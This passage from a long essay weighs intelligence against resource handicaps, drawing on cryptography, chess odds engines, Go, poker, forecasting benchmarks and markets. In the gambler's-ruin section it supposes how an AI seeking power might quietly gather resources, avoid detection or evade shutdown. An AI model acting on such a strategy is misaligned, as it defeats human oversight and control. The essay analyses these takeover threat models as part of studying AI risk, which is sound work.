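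Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar approaches with other multiplication methods and failed. The key ingredient had been in print for more than 40 years, so the model found something experts had missed in published work. This is evidence against Chollet's suggestion that people with good tools are already near the bound on intelligence.

The practical gain is tiny. The exponents fall from 2 to 1.9992 and from 3 to 2.9995. Ignoring constant factors, the speed-ups are:

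- **3SUM on a billion numbers:** (10⁹)^0.0008 ≈ 1.017, or under 2%.
- **Shortest paths among a million points:** (10⁶)^0.0005 ≈ 1.007, or under 1%.

A list would need about 10³⁷⁶ numbers for 3SUM to run twice as fast, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. The new methods also have constant factors that Alman and Vassilevska Williams call "enormous", so the old methods would probably still be faster on any real list or map.

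Later the same month, algorithms from OpenAI and Anthropic refuted a more famous assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis. This hypothesis, from 1999, held that the work of solving satisfiability must grow at least as fast as 2 to the power of some fixed fraction of *n*, even when each condition involves only three variables. With the new algorithms, the exponent grows slightly more slowly than *n*. Brunner and colleagues show that most conclusions researchers had drawn from the hypothesis survive almost unchanged if they are based on a weaker hypothesis from 1990 instead.

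The new satisfiability algorithms are even less usable than the one for 3SUM. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (Majdoddin, 2026) estimates that Anthropic's version would overtake the best existing methods only on formulas with about 2 to the power of 2.2 trillion variables. Majdoddin's improvements lower the exponent to 8.6 billion, but he also argues mathematically that no algorithm built on the same general plan could gain anything below about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables. *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* (Szeider) reports that OpenAI's algorithm tries every combination on any input that would fit in a computer's memory.

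A long record of failed attempts is therefore weak evidence that a barrier is real, at least when the attempts were all human. It may still be good evidence that no large practical gain is near. Alman and Vassilevska Williams expect that further work can lower their exponents, but their technique gives no such speed-up for the four-number version of 3SUM. No discovery will overturn a proved result, such as the one about chess on large boards.

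### Cryptography: hardness that protects the weaker side

In cryptography, the defender sets a hard problem that only the attacker has to solve, whereas in chess both players face the same one. Someone with the key can decrypt a message in an instant, while someone without it may have to try every possible key. Approximate answers don't help, because a key that is almost right usually produces gibberish. The defender also picks keys at random, which in a well-designed system makes the typical case about as hard as the worst.

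Encryption keys are commonly 128 bits long. An attacker testing a billion billion keys a second would need about 11 trillion years to try every possible key. Each additional bit doubles that time and adds almost no work for the defender. A defender can therefore cancel out a millionfold increase in the attacker's computing power by adding 20 bits, which is unusually little effort for a weak side holding off a much stronger one.

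The protection disappears if the attacker finds a method much faster than trying every key. Nobody has proved that no such method exists for the ciphers in everyday use. Westerbaan (2023), in *Hypothetical scenario; Post AI cryptography?*, wrote that cryptography rests on the hope that breaking it takes a minimum amount of effort, and that this hope had proved wrong before. Westerbaan added that a much faster method may not exist, in which case even future AI would make no difference.

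AI systems have since begun to find faster methods. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* reported a new attack on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher, and an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme. Neither attack affected systems in use.

In November Anthropic published results on lattice cryptography, which hides secrets in geometric problems about grids of points in many dimensions. It is a leading form of *post-quantum* cryptography, which is designed to withstand future quantum computers. The main result is a quantum attack on lattices with a special structure, which some US standards use. As the structured parts get larger, the work the attack requires grows much more slowly than experts had believed possible.

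In CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a panel of cryptographers concluded that the attack would take more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations against the actual standards, even at the lowest security settings. That is far more than earlier attacks, which were already infeasible. The standards resist the attack partly because they gain security by adding more structured parts of a fixed size instead of making each part larger. CIRG expects the attack to improve but does not know whether improvements will threaten the standards. It also reports that Anthropic found no better attack that runs on ordinary computers, and that other results in the collection strengthen the case for lattices without the special structure. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, said on 3 December that it remained confident in its post-quantum standards but urged organisations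 to adopt them much faster.

A separate set of discoveries is more serious because it affects cryptography already in use. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced on 5 December that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had independently found weaknesses in some of the mathematics that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the post-quantum standards, but they have not published their methods. Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, quotes Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, who had been briefed. Prince advised people to assume the problem affects anything using RSA or elliptic curves, two older systems that secure much of the world's online traffic. British officials also saw no immediate threat.

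Defenders had some warning this time because the companies reported their discovery to the US government. A hostile agent that made the same discovery could have kept it secret and read other people's messages until someone else noticed. Replacements already exist, but switching to them is slow even with a warning. Anthropic and OpenAI sped up a schedule that had several years to run, and they still plan to finish converting their own systems only in the first half of 2027. New cryptography also can't protect information that was intercepted under the old encryption. In an advisory that Tsai quotes, the US National Security Agency warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information in the hope of decrypting it later.

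The one-time pad is a cipher that no discovery can break. It combines the message with a random key of the same length, which sender and receiver use once and then destroy. Without the key, every possible message of that length is equally consistent with the encrypted text, so an intelligent attacker has nothing to work out. American codebreakers nevertheless read some Soviet messages from the 1940s that used such pads, because the Soviet makers had printed some pages twice.

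## Chess without a queen: skill against handicaps, luck and hidden cards

A strong chess player can give a weaker opponent a chance by starting the game with a piece missing, which is called giving *odds*. Odds games are a simple test of the claim that a large enough lead in intelligence makes up for a poor starting position, because the handicap is exact and people can play thousands of games.

The physicist Arpad Elo devised the usual scale of playing strength. If two players' ratings differ by *D* points, the stronger one's expected score in an even game, with a draw counting as half a win, is

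1 / (1 + 10^(−*D*/400)).

A rating lead of 100 points gives an expected score of 64%, 200 points gives 76% and 400 points gives 91%. This is Tullock's contest formula with *r* = 1, if every 400 points multiplies a player's strength by ten. On the scale used by FIDE, the international chess federation, an international master is typically around 2400, a grandmaster 2500 or more, and the world's best player about 2850. The chess program Stockfish 14 has an estimated rating of about 3550, so someone rated 1100 should score about one point against it in 1.3 million games.

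### Nine wins out of ten

In 2023 the writer titotal, rated about 1100, played Stockfish with various pieces missing from its side and described the results in *When do brains beat brawn in chess*. Without its queen, Stockfish lost nine games out of ten.

titotal's method was to avoid large blunders and exchange pieces at every opportunity. By the usual count, in which a pawn is worth one point and a queen nine, titotal began with 39 points against 30, or 30% more. If both sides lose all their bishops and knights, the count becomes 27 against 18, or 50% more. Exchanges also leave the stronger player with fewer pieces to set traps with.

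Other handicaps helped titotal less. When Stockfish played without its two bishops, titotal won about half the games. When Stockfish played without a rook, titotal lost about 20 games in a row before managing a draw, and played about 30 more before winning one. A rook usually stays in its corner until late in the game, so the early stages were much like an equal game, and Stockfish had often won back most of the missing material before titotal could use the extra rook.

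The value of a handicap also depends on who receives it. titotal quotes the grandmaster Larry Kaufman, who estimated that an extra knight is worth about 1,000 rating points to an international master but perhaps 50 to an average eight-year-old, because young children often lose pieces by accident.

titotal concluded that some imbalance of resources is always too great for intelligence to overcome, and that humans might therefore defeat a much more intelligent AI if they discovered its plans early. Critics replied that Stockfish was the wrong program for the test. It looks for the best move against a perfect opponent, so it has no reason to prefer a trap that a beginner would fall into. A commenter also raised a concern of the essayist Gwern's, that chess engines get little training on positions with such unequal material. If the critics were right, a program built for unequal games should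 do much better.

### Building an engine for unequal games

Volunteers working with Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program based on the methods of DeepMind's AlphaZero, have built a version that plays at odds. The first version, announced in the project's *Play with knight odds against Lc0 on lichess* (2023), accepted challenges on the chess site Lichess and started each game without one of its knights. It used an ordinary Leela network and a setting called *contempt*, which makes the program treat its opponent as weaker and avoid simple positions that are likely to end in a draw. The grandmaster Matthew Sadler explains that this helps because, in games at odds, playing the best moves matters much less than keeping up the tension, even if that means losing another pawn or two.

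Contempt was not enough for larger handicaps. According to Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024), the ordinary networks played worse the more pieces they were missing, and they were especially poor without bishops, which they seemed to "hallucinate" back onto the board. That supports Gwern's concern. The developers therefore trained networks specifically for odds games. Marcogio9's *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (2024) explains that in the training games, the earlier version of Leela played a knight down against an engine that imitated strong human play.

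Two matches at knight odds give a rough measure of the gain from specialised training. In March 2024 the grandmaster David Navara beat the version that relied on contempt, with six wins, two losses and two draws. In December Awonder Liang, a grandmaster with almost the same rating, had one win, six losses and seven draws against the specialised network, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025). The new training changed both the positions the network had seen and the kind of opponent it had met, so the comparison cannot show which of the two objections to titotal's test mattered more.

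A later change to Leela's search isolates the second objection. Leela explores possible continuations one at a time and gives more attention to replies that have turned out well, so the longer it searches, the closer the replies it considers for the opponent get to perfect play. But a side without its queen loses to perfect play whatever it does, so a longer search tends to reject the tricky moves that might have beaten a human.

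Joshi (2025), in *Search-contempt*, prevents this by limiting the search on the opponent's side only. Once the program has looked at an opponent's position a set number of times, it freezes the proportions in which it has tried each reply, and from then on it picks replies at random in those proportions. A tempting mistake keeps its share even if deeper search shows that it loses. On Leela's own turns, the search keeps improving as usual. Joshi tested both kinds of search without a queen against the same fixed opponent:

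| Positions searched per move | Wins with ordinary search | Wins with search-contempt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

Searching more than 800 positions made the ordinary program play worse, but the same extra computation was very useful once the program had a realistic model of its opponent. Someone who had tested only the ordinary search could easily have concluded that more intelligence stops helping at queen odds, when the program was actually held back by its unrealistic model of its opponent.

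### How much material Leela can give away

The new search added about 150 rating points to the odds bots' performance against people online. By 2025 they were beating some of the world's best players at *blitz*, in which each player has only a few minutes for the whole game. Kaufman, who helps to run the bots, reports in the forum thread *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (2025) that Fabiano Caruana, then second in the world rankings, lost 8.5–0.5 to Leela at knight odds. Hikaru Nakamura, another top player, lost to Leela 14–2 at knight odds and 9.5–4.5 at rook odds, according to Kaufman's *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (2025). He drew a third match at queen odds, but it was played at *bullet*, which is faster than blitz.

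People do better in slow games. In January 2025 the grandmaster Joel Benjamin, a former US champion, played eight games against Leela, which started each game without one of its knights. Each player had an hour plus 30 seconds per move, though Leela took only a second or two over each move. Benjamin won two games, lost one and drew five.

The most careful test took place on 29 November 2025, when 19 strong players played Leela at a chess club in Jerusalem. The players had 90 minutes each plus 30 seconds per move, were offered prizes for wins and draws, and could not use a computer. Leela ran on a home computer and played up to 12 games at once, at blitz speed. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem*, Leela started 31 games without a rook, of which it won 18, drew 8 and lost 5.

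Leela scored 18 + 4 = 22 points out of 31, or 71%, which corresponds to a lead of 155 rating points under Elo's formula. Its opponents' average rating was 2166, so it performed at 2321, roughly the level of a FIDE master, the title below international master. The humans who beat it had to play extremely well. According to a Stockfish analysis, all the human winners had an accuracy of at least 97%, and some players lost with 90–92%.

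Kaufman estimates from these games that, at classical speed, an international master rated about 2400 would score 50% at rook odds, and a strong grandmaster rated about 2600 would score 50% at knight odds. Two of the players in Jerusalem also tried knight odds, and both lost.

In March 2026 Kaufman offered $300 to the first titled player to come out ahead over 30 consecutive blitz games in which Leela gave up its queen in exchange for one of the opponent's knights. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that Leela scored more than 86% in the first 300 games against the strongest entrants, mostly international masters. Kaufman then allowed an extra second per move, which mattered because beating Leela took more than 70 moves on average. Several grandmasters still failed before Jeffery Xiong, one of the best blitz players in the world, won the prize with an overall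 score of 20–14, despite losing more games than he won on the first day. Kaufman next set a challenge in which Leela plays without either knight, and expected that only another player of about Xiong's strength would win it.

titotal's nine wins therefore say much more about Stockfish than about what skill can do without a queen. But titotal's general point survives. A player with an extra queen and enough skill to avoid serious mistakes will beat any opponent, because the starting position is a win. Leela's developers moved the break-even point a long way, and nobody knows how much further it can go.

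### Why slower games help the human

At rook odds in blitz, Leela won 39 games, drew 11 and lost 9 against grandmasters in the world's top 50. That is a performance rating of 2909, nearly 600 points above its result in Jerusalem. Leela used about the same time per move in both cases, so the difference came from how the humans played.

The player with the extra piece starts with a winning position and only has to avoid losing the advantage. Leela can make errors more likely, but it cannot win without them, and the player makes fewer with more time. Leela Chess Zero's *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess* concludes that for anyone good enough to beat the bot in long games, there must be a "fair time control", a speed at which the two sides are evenly matched.

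Speed is therefore a considerable advantage to a side that is short of resources, if it can hurry its opponent. A defender who can postpone or undo a decision gets some of the benefit of having more time to think.

Online results probably overstate Leela's strength. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, which graphs games by handicap and rating, suggests that people who start winning move on to a harder challenge, while those who keep losing stay at the same handicap. Visitors may also copy Leela's fast pace, or give up early because the games are unrated and they can always have a rematch. One person played more than a thousand of the games in one group at the largest handicap. The Jerusalem games avoided most of these problems, but Leela may have performed above 2321 there, because 12 of the 17 players at rook odds were between 12 and 23 years old, and young players are often better than their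 ratings.

People can also learn to beat a particular version of Leela. In *Beating Leela Knight Odds With A Gambit By Paul Morphy*, the Lichess player ArnieChipmunk describes doing this at knight odds. After several failures, ArnieChipmunk found that Leela would enter an eighteenth-century opening that suits the player with the extra knight, and eventually won with it. Leela does not learn between games, so a patient opponent can keep searching until they find a line it handles badly.

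### Go: a small lead and a large blind spot

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board of 361 points, each trying to surround more territory. A handicap lets the weaker player start with extra stones. Go players commonly estimate that top professionals need two or three extra stones for an even match with the best programs. In 2019 Lee Sedol, who had lost to DeepMind's AlphaGo three years earlier, played two games with a two-stone handicap against the South Korean program HanDol, winning one and losing the other.

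A handicap of two or three stones is worth roughly 20 to 35 points of territory, less than a tenth of the board. By that measure, the best humans are fairly close to the machines. But without a handicap they lose almost every game, because a program that gains a fraction of a point on each move is well ahead by the end.

Superhuman programs can still have gaps that a weak player can exploit. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* shows a blocked chess position in which White has extra pieces but cannot break through. People see that it is a draw, but Stockfish rates White as winning until someone plays the moves out.

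In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues found a far more damaging gap in the play of KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs, by training an AI opponent specifically to beat it. The opponent won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, even though it was weak enough for human amateurs to beat easily. It mainly won by letting KataGo form a ring of connected stones and then gradually surrounding the ring, a danger KataGo did not detect until it was too late. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the research team, learned the method and won 14 games out of 15 without a computer's help.

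In 2024 members of the same group tested three defences. They trained KataGo on positions of this kind, trained it repeatedly against new attackers, and built a Go program with a different type of neural network. Some defences stopped the known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all three, mostly with variations on the same ring.

KataGo's weakness counts against the assumption that a much stronger agent wins every kind of encounter, but relying on such weaknesses for defence is less reassuring. The researchers found this one by training against a fixed copy of KataGo over a very large number of games. People could search for similar weaknesses in an AI system while they control copies of it, but they are unlikely to discover one during a conflict.

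### Poker: how long skill takes to show

Chess and Go have no dice or hidden pieces. In poker, the cards are random and each player sees only some of them, so a much better player can easily lose over an evening.

Poker players measure results in *big blinds*, the larger of the two forced bets that begin each hand. Suppose a player wins 5 big blinds per 100 hands on average, which is a good rate, and that luck moves the result of each 100 hands by a standard deviation of 100. Over *N* blocks of 100 hands, the standard error of the average is 100/√*N*. For an edge of 5 to stand out from luck at the usual 95% level, it must be 1.96 times the standard error:

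5 = 1.96 × 100/√*N*, so *N* ≈ 1,537.

That is about 154,000 hands. Even then, the player would pass the test only half the time, because luck is as likely to pull the results below the average as above it. An 80% chance of passing requires about 314,000 hands.

The better player is more likely to be ahead long before anyone can prove who is better, but the advantage builds slowly:

| Hands played | Chance that the better player is ahead |
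|---|---|
| 100 | 52% |
| 1,000 | 56% |
| 10,000 | 69% |
| 100,000 | 94% |

The number of hands needed to detect an edge falls with the square of its size. In 2017 Libratus, a program from Carnegie Mellon University, beat four professionals at two-player no-limit hold'em by 14.7 big blinds per 100 hands over 120,000 hands. With the standard deviation assumed above, about 18,000 hands would be enough to detect an edge that large.

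Researchers can also remove some of the luck from the results. In 2019 Pluribus, a program from Carnegie Mellon and Facebook, beat professionals at six-player tables by 4.8 big blinds per 100 hands. Its developers needed only 10,000 hands to show this, because they adjusted each result for the luck of the cards. The adjustment left a standard deviation of about 25 big blinds per 100 hands, a quarter of the 100 assumed above, so the same precision requires a sixteenth as many hands.

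Skill also has a limit in two-player poker, because some mixture of bets, calls and folds cannot lose on average to any opponent, however intelligent. In 2015 Michael Bowling and colleagues at the University of Alberta computed a strategy for the simpler game of limit hold'em that comes extremely close to this. Even a superintelligence would win less than a thousandth of a big blind per hand against it on average, too little to distinguish from luck in a human lifetime of play. The strategy is a very large table of probabilities. A weaker side that can compute a good enough defence in advance does not need to match its opponent's intelligence.

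Few games are simple enough for that. In the board game Stratego, each player has 40 pieces whose ranks the opponent cannot see. DeepMind's DeepNash won 84% of its online games against expert humans in 2022 but did not clearly surpass the best of them. In 2025, a program called Ataraxos reached a far superhuman level after training that cost only a few thousand dollars. Hidden information made the game hard for earlier programs but did not put a low limit on skill.

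### A bid that an agent can make only once

The poker table suggests that an agent with a modest edge should prefer many small contests to a single large one. A standard formula for gambling shows how much this matters. Suppose an agent wins each even bet with probability *p* and loses it with probability *q* = 1 − *p*. If it starts with *i* of the *n* chips on the table and bets one chip at a time, its chance of winning every chip is

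(1 − (*q*/*p*)^*i*) / (1 − (*q*/*p*)^*n*).

A small advantage in skill can overcome a large shortage of resources if an agent can use it repeatedly and survive its losses. For example, an agent might hold a tenth of all the wealth, bet one chip at a time and win 55% of its bets. If it starts with one chip out of ten, each bet risks as much as it began with, and it wins all the chips 21% of the time. If the same wealth is divided into smaller chips, so that it starts with ten out of 100, it wins them all 87% of the time.

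This is good support for the third step of the argument from intelligence to power, but it assumes that the other players keep playing. The patient strategy takes 766 bets on average, compared with 11 for the hasty one. Casinos notice gamblers who keep winning and ban them. People who saw an AI system keep winning contests might also stop trading with it or restrict its access.

An agent that expects people to shut it down after one open attempt cannot use repetition in this way. In Jerusalem, Leela won 58% of its games at rook odds. That is impressive for a match, but if a draw counts as failure, a single attempt with similar chances would fail about 42% of the time. A cautious agent might therefore wait and quietly gather resources until its handicap was smaller, or try only when the attempt was unlikely to be traced to it.

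Leela also practised before it played people. Its developers had an exact simulator of chess and an engine that imitated human players, so Leela could lose any number of practice games without consequence. No comparable simulator exists for governments, armies and markets. An AI could rehearse parts of a plan, such as breaking into copies of common software, but it would first face the combined response of people and institutions in the real attempt, and the humans would have no practice either.

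In other ways, a clever player who starts with little has better chances in the real world than in chess. Real contestants can buy more resources partway through, persuade the opponent's allies to change sides and hold forces back until they are needed, none of which chess allows. titotal acknowledges that these options mostly favour the more intelligent side. But titotal also points out that an AI discovered early might still depend on humans for its power and servers, which gives humans a way to shut it down that has no equivalent in chess.

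The matches also ban human players from using chess engines, a kind of help that a real conflict would allow. Kaufman would not pay the March prize to anyone suspected of using an engine, and in the forum thread *Queen for Knight challenge* (2026) he explains that longer games for money carry a greater risk of undetectable cheating. The ban is necessary because a beginner with an extra queen and a free copy of Stockfish would beat Leela every time, so Leela's advantage in these matches depends on its opponents playing without computer help.

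## Forecasting world events: AI systems against the best human forecasters

In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that AI will not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the humans work in teams and have simple automated tools. They expect forecasting to differ in this way from chess, where programs far surpass the best human players. They argue that geopolitical events are partly random, so forecasts of them have a high *irreducible error* that no forecaster can remove, and that skilled people are already close to this limit.

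Scott Alexander disagrees with much of the essay, but in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* he admits he has found no decisive refutation of this prediction and calls it a great test case. If AI stops improving at the level of the best human forecasters, Narayanan and Kapoor may also be right about other skills, such as persuasion and research. If it keeps improving, those skills may have no ceiling near the human level either.

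### The score of a perfect forecaster

The usual measure of accuracy for yes-or-no questions is the *Brier score*. It is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

Suppose an event has a true chance of 70%, and a perfect forecaster gives exactly that probability. If the event happens, the score is (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09. If it doesn't, the score is 0.7² = 0.49. The expected score is

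0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21.

No forecaster can expect to do better on that event. More generally, if the true chance is *q* and the forecast is *p*, the expected score is

*q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)².

The first term is the error no forecaster can avoid, and the second is the error the forecaster adds. Someone who says 60% when the true chance is 70% will score 0.22 on average, only 0.01 worse than someone who says 70%. It would take about 320 such questions to distinguish that difference from luck, by the same calculation as for the poker players.

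Real scores are just as noisy. The day after the November 2026 US elections, with Alaska's Senate race still undecided, Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) put its forecasters' average score for 16 races at 0.086 if the Democrat won Alaska and 0.108 if the Republican did, so that one race could make the score about a quarter worse.

The "true chance" of an event also depends on what a forecaster can find out. If each event in a large set looks 70% likely, a forecaster who predicts 70% for all of them has an expected Brier score of 0.21. A more diligent forecaster might discover that half of the events are 90% likely and the other half 50%. That forecaster's expected score is the average of 0.09 and 0.25, or 0.17, so 0.21 was not the lowest achievable score. Human scores alone therefore can't show how close people are to the irreducible error,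 because a forecaster who lacks a crucial fact can get the same score as one who faces real randomness.

A 2010 study by Goel, Reeves and colleagues found that prediction markets, where people bet on events, were only 3% more accurate than simple statistical models for sports and 6% for films. This offers some support for a low ceiling on accuracy, but a 3% gain could be a large share of the possible improvement. As Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* points out, the percentages refer to root mean squared error, which for yes-or-no questions is the square root of the Brier score. For an event with a 70% chance, a forecaster who knows the exact odds has an error of √0.21 = 0.458, only 8% lower than the 0.5 of someone who always says 50%. Alexander puts the chance that AI will go past the human level at about 70%.

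### ForecastBench

Testing an AI system on past events is unreliable, because it may have learned the answers in training or may find them in a search. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) therefore tests systems only on questions about the future. It compares their forecasts with the median forecast of a group of *superforecasters*, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments.

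Half of the questions are *dataset questions*, which a program generates from regularly updated statistics such as share prices and counts of armed conflicts. The other half are *market questions*, taken from prediction markets and forecasting websites. Market questions more often require judgement about one-off events, although some concern sports results or temperatures.

In 2024 the median member of the public ranked second, behind the superforecasters. By October 2025 many AI models had overtaken the public, which had fallen to 22nd, according to *AI Forecasting in 2026*, a review by the forecasting website Metaculus. The best model then had a Brier score (lower is better) of 0.101, adjusted for the difficulty of the questions, against 0.081 for the superforecasters. The best AI scores were improving by 0.016 a year, and the trend projected parity with the superforecasters in November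 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* cites two earlier guesses of how long AI would need to reach parity. The statistician Nate Silver had expected 10 to 15 years, and the economist Tyler Cowen one or two.

Cowen was closer. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and collects forecasts from several models. Another model then reviews their reasoning and produces the final probability. The superforecasters still ranked first overall, but if they and Cassi's system were equally accurate,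 chance would produce a lead at least that large 41% of the time. On market questions, Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters. The institute described the results as more consistent with parity than with AI being better.

### The dispute over the human baseline

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected within days. Its *Not So Fast* argues that the AI systems keep improving while the human forecasts all date from July 2024. The superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their answers, whereas they normally discuss questions and revise their forecasts as news arrives. *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)*, also from Good Judgment, adds that the superforecasters faced many questions under severe time pressure, with about eight people answering each one, while the company uses at least 16 even for its smallest jobs.

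Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the answer, but its point about teams is important. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction was mainly about teams, and experiments in the Good Judgment Project, the research programme from which the company grew, found that teams consistently beat individuals. The age of the human forecasts matters less, since people have probably not become much better at forecasting in two years without AI. But because of that age gap, the humans and the newer AI systems answered different questions, so the comparison relies on a statistical adjustment for question difficulty.

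That adjustment can mislead anyone looking for a plateau. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, found that the superforecasters' published score on market questions fell from 80.3 in April to 75.6 in August (higher is better), although their forecasts had not changed. The scale depends on how hard the whole pool of questions is, and the pool had become harder. The human score is also based on only 57 resolved market questions.

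Dominus also points out that people and AI systems both saw a recent market price for each market question. The institute's own test models scored 68.1 with the price and 51.5 without it, barely better than the 50 they would get by always answering 50%. Two forecasters who start from the same price and adjust it slightly will get similar scores whether or not they are near the irreducible error.

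Many AI systems have also been tested, and the top scorer in a large group is likely to have been lucky. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes a forecaster who expected one of them to eventually beat the human score by chance. But a reader of the institute's October update thought the test was unfair to AI, because it compared a single model with the median forecast of a crowd, which is usually more accurate than the forecasts of its individual members. That complaint applies less to a system like Cassi's, which combines several models.

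The institute planned to collect new superforecasts in autumn 2026, but no results had appeared by early December.

### FutureEval: a new match each season

Metaculus runs a test called FutureEval that avoids several of these problems. Ten professional forecasters, chosen for their records on the site, answer the same questions as the AI systems, or bots, in the same season. The professionals have three days for each question and can see and discuss one another's forecasts. The bots answer in the final hour and a half and cannot see the professionals' forecasts. Metaculus picks the ten best bots using a separate set of questions, so bots are not selected for being lucky on the questions used in the comparison. It then combines each group's forecasts, usually by taking the median.

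The score for each question is 100 × ln(*b*/*h*), where *b* and *h* are the probabilities that the bots and the humans gave to what happened. A score of −20 means the bots' probability was about 18% lower than the humans', and zero means the two were equal.

| Season | Bots' average score against the professionals | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
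| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.5 to 6.0 |

Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the professionals' lead of 0.26 points was far from significant (*p* = 0.935). The last interval in the table is derived from this *p*-value. Four of the ten professionals beat every bot, compared with nine in the spring. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, much worse than the ten best, so adding lower-quality bots, whether copies or rivals, did not make up for weaker forecasting.

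If both teams had been at the floor in the spring match, they would have given nearly identical probabilities. But *FutureEval Spring Results* reports an interval which implies that the score typically varied by about 18 points from one question to the next, roughly what would happen if one team always gave the true chance of 70% and the other said 60%. At least one team therefore had room to improve, though in this example the better team's average lead would be only about two points. This calculation doesn't account for any useful information that both teams missed.

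The professionals did better on 64% of the spring questions, but the bots' wins were often larger. The bots did better on questions that asked for a number, such as the price of petrol, and worse on yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions, although Metaculus warns that these groups of questions were small.

### Will the scores flatten or keep rising?

The bots' scores should level off around zero if people are near the irreducible error, and become clearly positive if they are not. The summer result fits both possibilities. Metaculus estimates that leading AI models improve by about 0.9 points a month. Starting from −1.25 in the spring, four more months at that rate would put the bots about 2.4 points ahead. The summer match had a margin of error of about six points and would have needed roughly seven times as many questions to detect so small a lead. By summer 2027, the same trend would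 put the bots about 13 points ahead, which should be large enough to detect in a match of the same size. That agrees with Alexander's July 2026 estimate that the answer would start to become clear within a year and be decisive within two.

A plateau would still need careful interpretation, because AI can also improve the human forecasts. *AI Forecasting in 2026* cites an experiment with 991 people in which an assistant based on GPT-4 Turbo, a model from 2023, made human forecasts 24–28% more accurate. If the professionals consult the same models that the bots use, the two teams could remain equally accurate however much the models improve. A better test of the limit on forecasting accuracy would also track people who work without AI and check whether the gap between them and everyone else keeps growing.

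In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), the forecaster Robert de Neufville gives a reason to expect further progress. He had argued a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best people on political and social questions, but he has changed his mind. He argues that people often rely on judgement because a full analysis would take too long, whereas an AI system can do a week of human research in half an hour. For one question, a system from Preseen, an AI forecasting company he works with, read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. He also notes that AI systems still can't open some web pages that people can, which should be fairly easy to fix. If he is right, part of the error that looks irreducible comes from a shortage of human time.

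The best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year, according to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026). In summer 2026 they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year, and it did. That miss alone proves little, since events with a 5% chance sometimes happen, but forecasters could correct for repeated errors in the same direction. Such errors show that people can be well short of the highest achievable accuracy in a fast-changing field, although Narayanan and Kapoor were writing about geopolitics.

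Even if forecasts could never exceed a fixed level of accuracy, AI would still be able to produce more of them than human experts. Alexander paid $8 for an AI forecast that took five minutes and cited 212 sources, while a team of superforecasters can cost thousands of dollars and take weeks. An agent could get forecasts for thousands of decisions that no human organisation would pay experts to study.

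ForecastBench and FutureEval mostly test predictions of what will happen. To choose between actions, an agent needs to know what would happen *if* it took each one, and skill at the first kind of prediction may not carry over to the second. About a year before Alexander's November article, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the stock market. The experts Alexander consulted thought AI was still behind the best superforecasters on such questions. The institute is now studying the problem with Freeciv, a computer strategy game. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and play on many times to measure that decision's actual effect.

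## Financial and prediction markets: turning better forecasts into wealth

Trading is the most direct way to turn good forecasts into money, one of the things a clever agent would need if it started with little. A trader who thinks a share is worth more than its price can buy it and wait for the price to rise. But the price already reflects the forecasts of everyone else who trades that share, and many of them are skilled and well equipped. According to the *efficient market hypothesis*, prices reflect all available information almost immediately. If so, a trader using that information can beat the market only by luck or by taking more risk.

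Grossman and Stiglitz pointed out in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980) that the efficient-market hypothesis, taken literally, undermines itself. If prices already reflected all information, people who paid for research would earn nothing from it and would stop. Prices would then reflect no research, and the first person to resume it would profit. A market can therefore settle only where prices are wrong by enough that the profit from correcting them covers the cost of the research.

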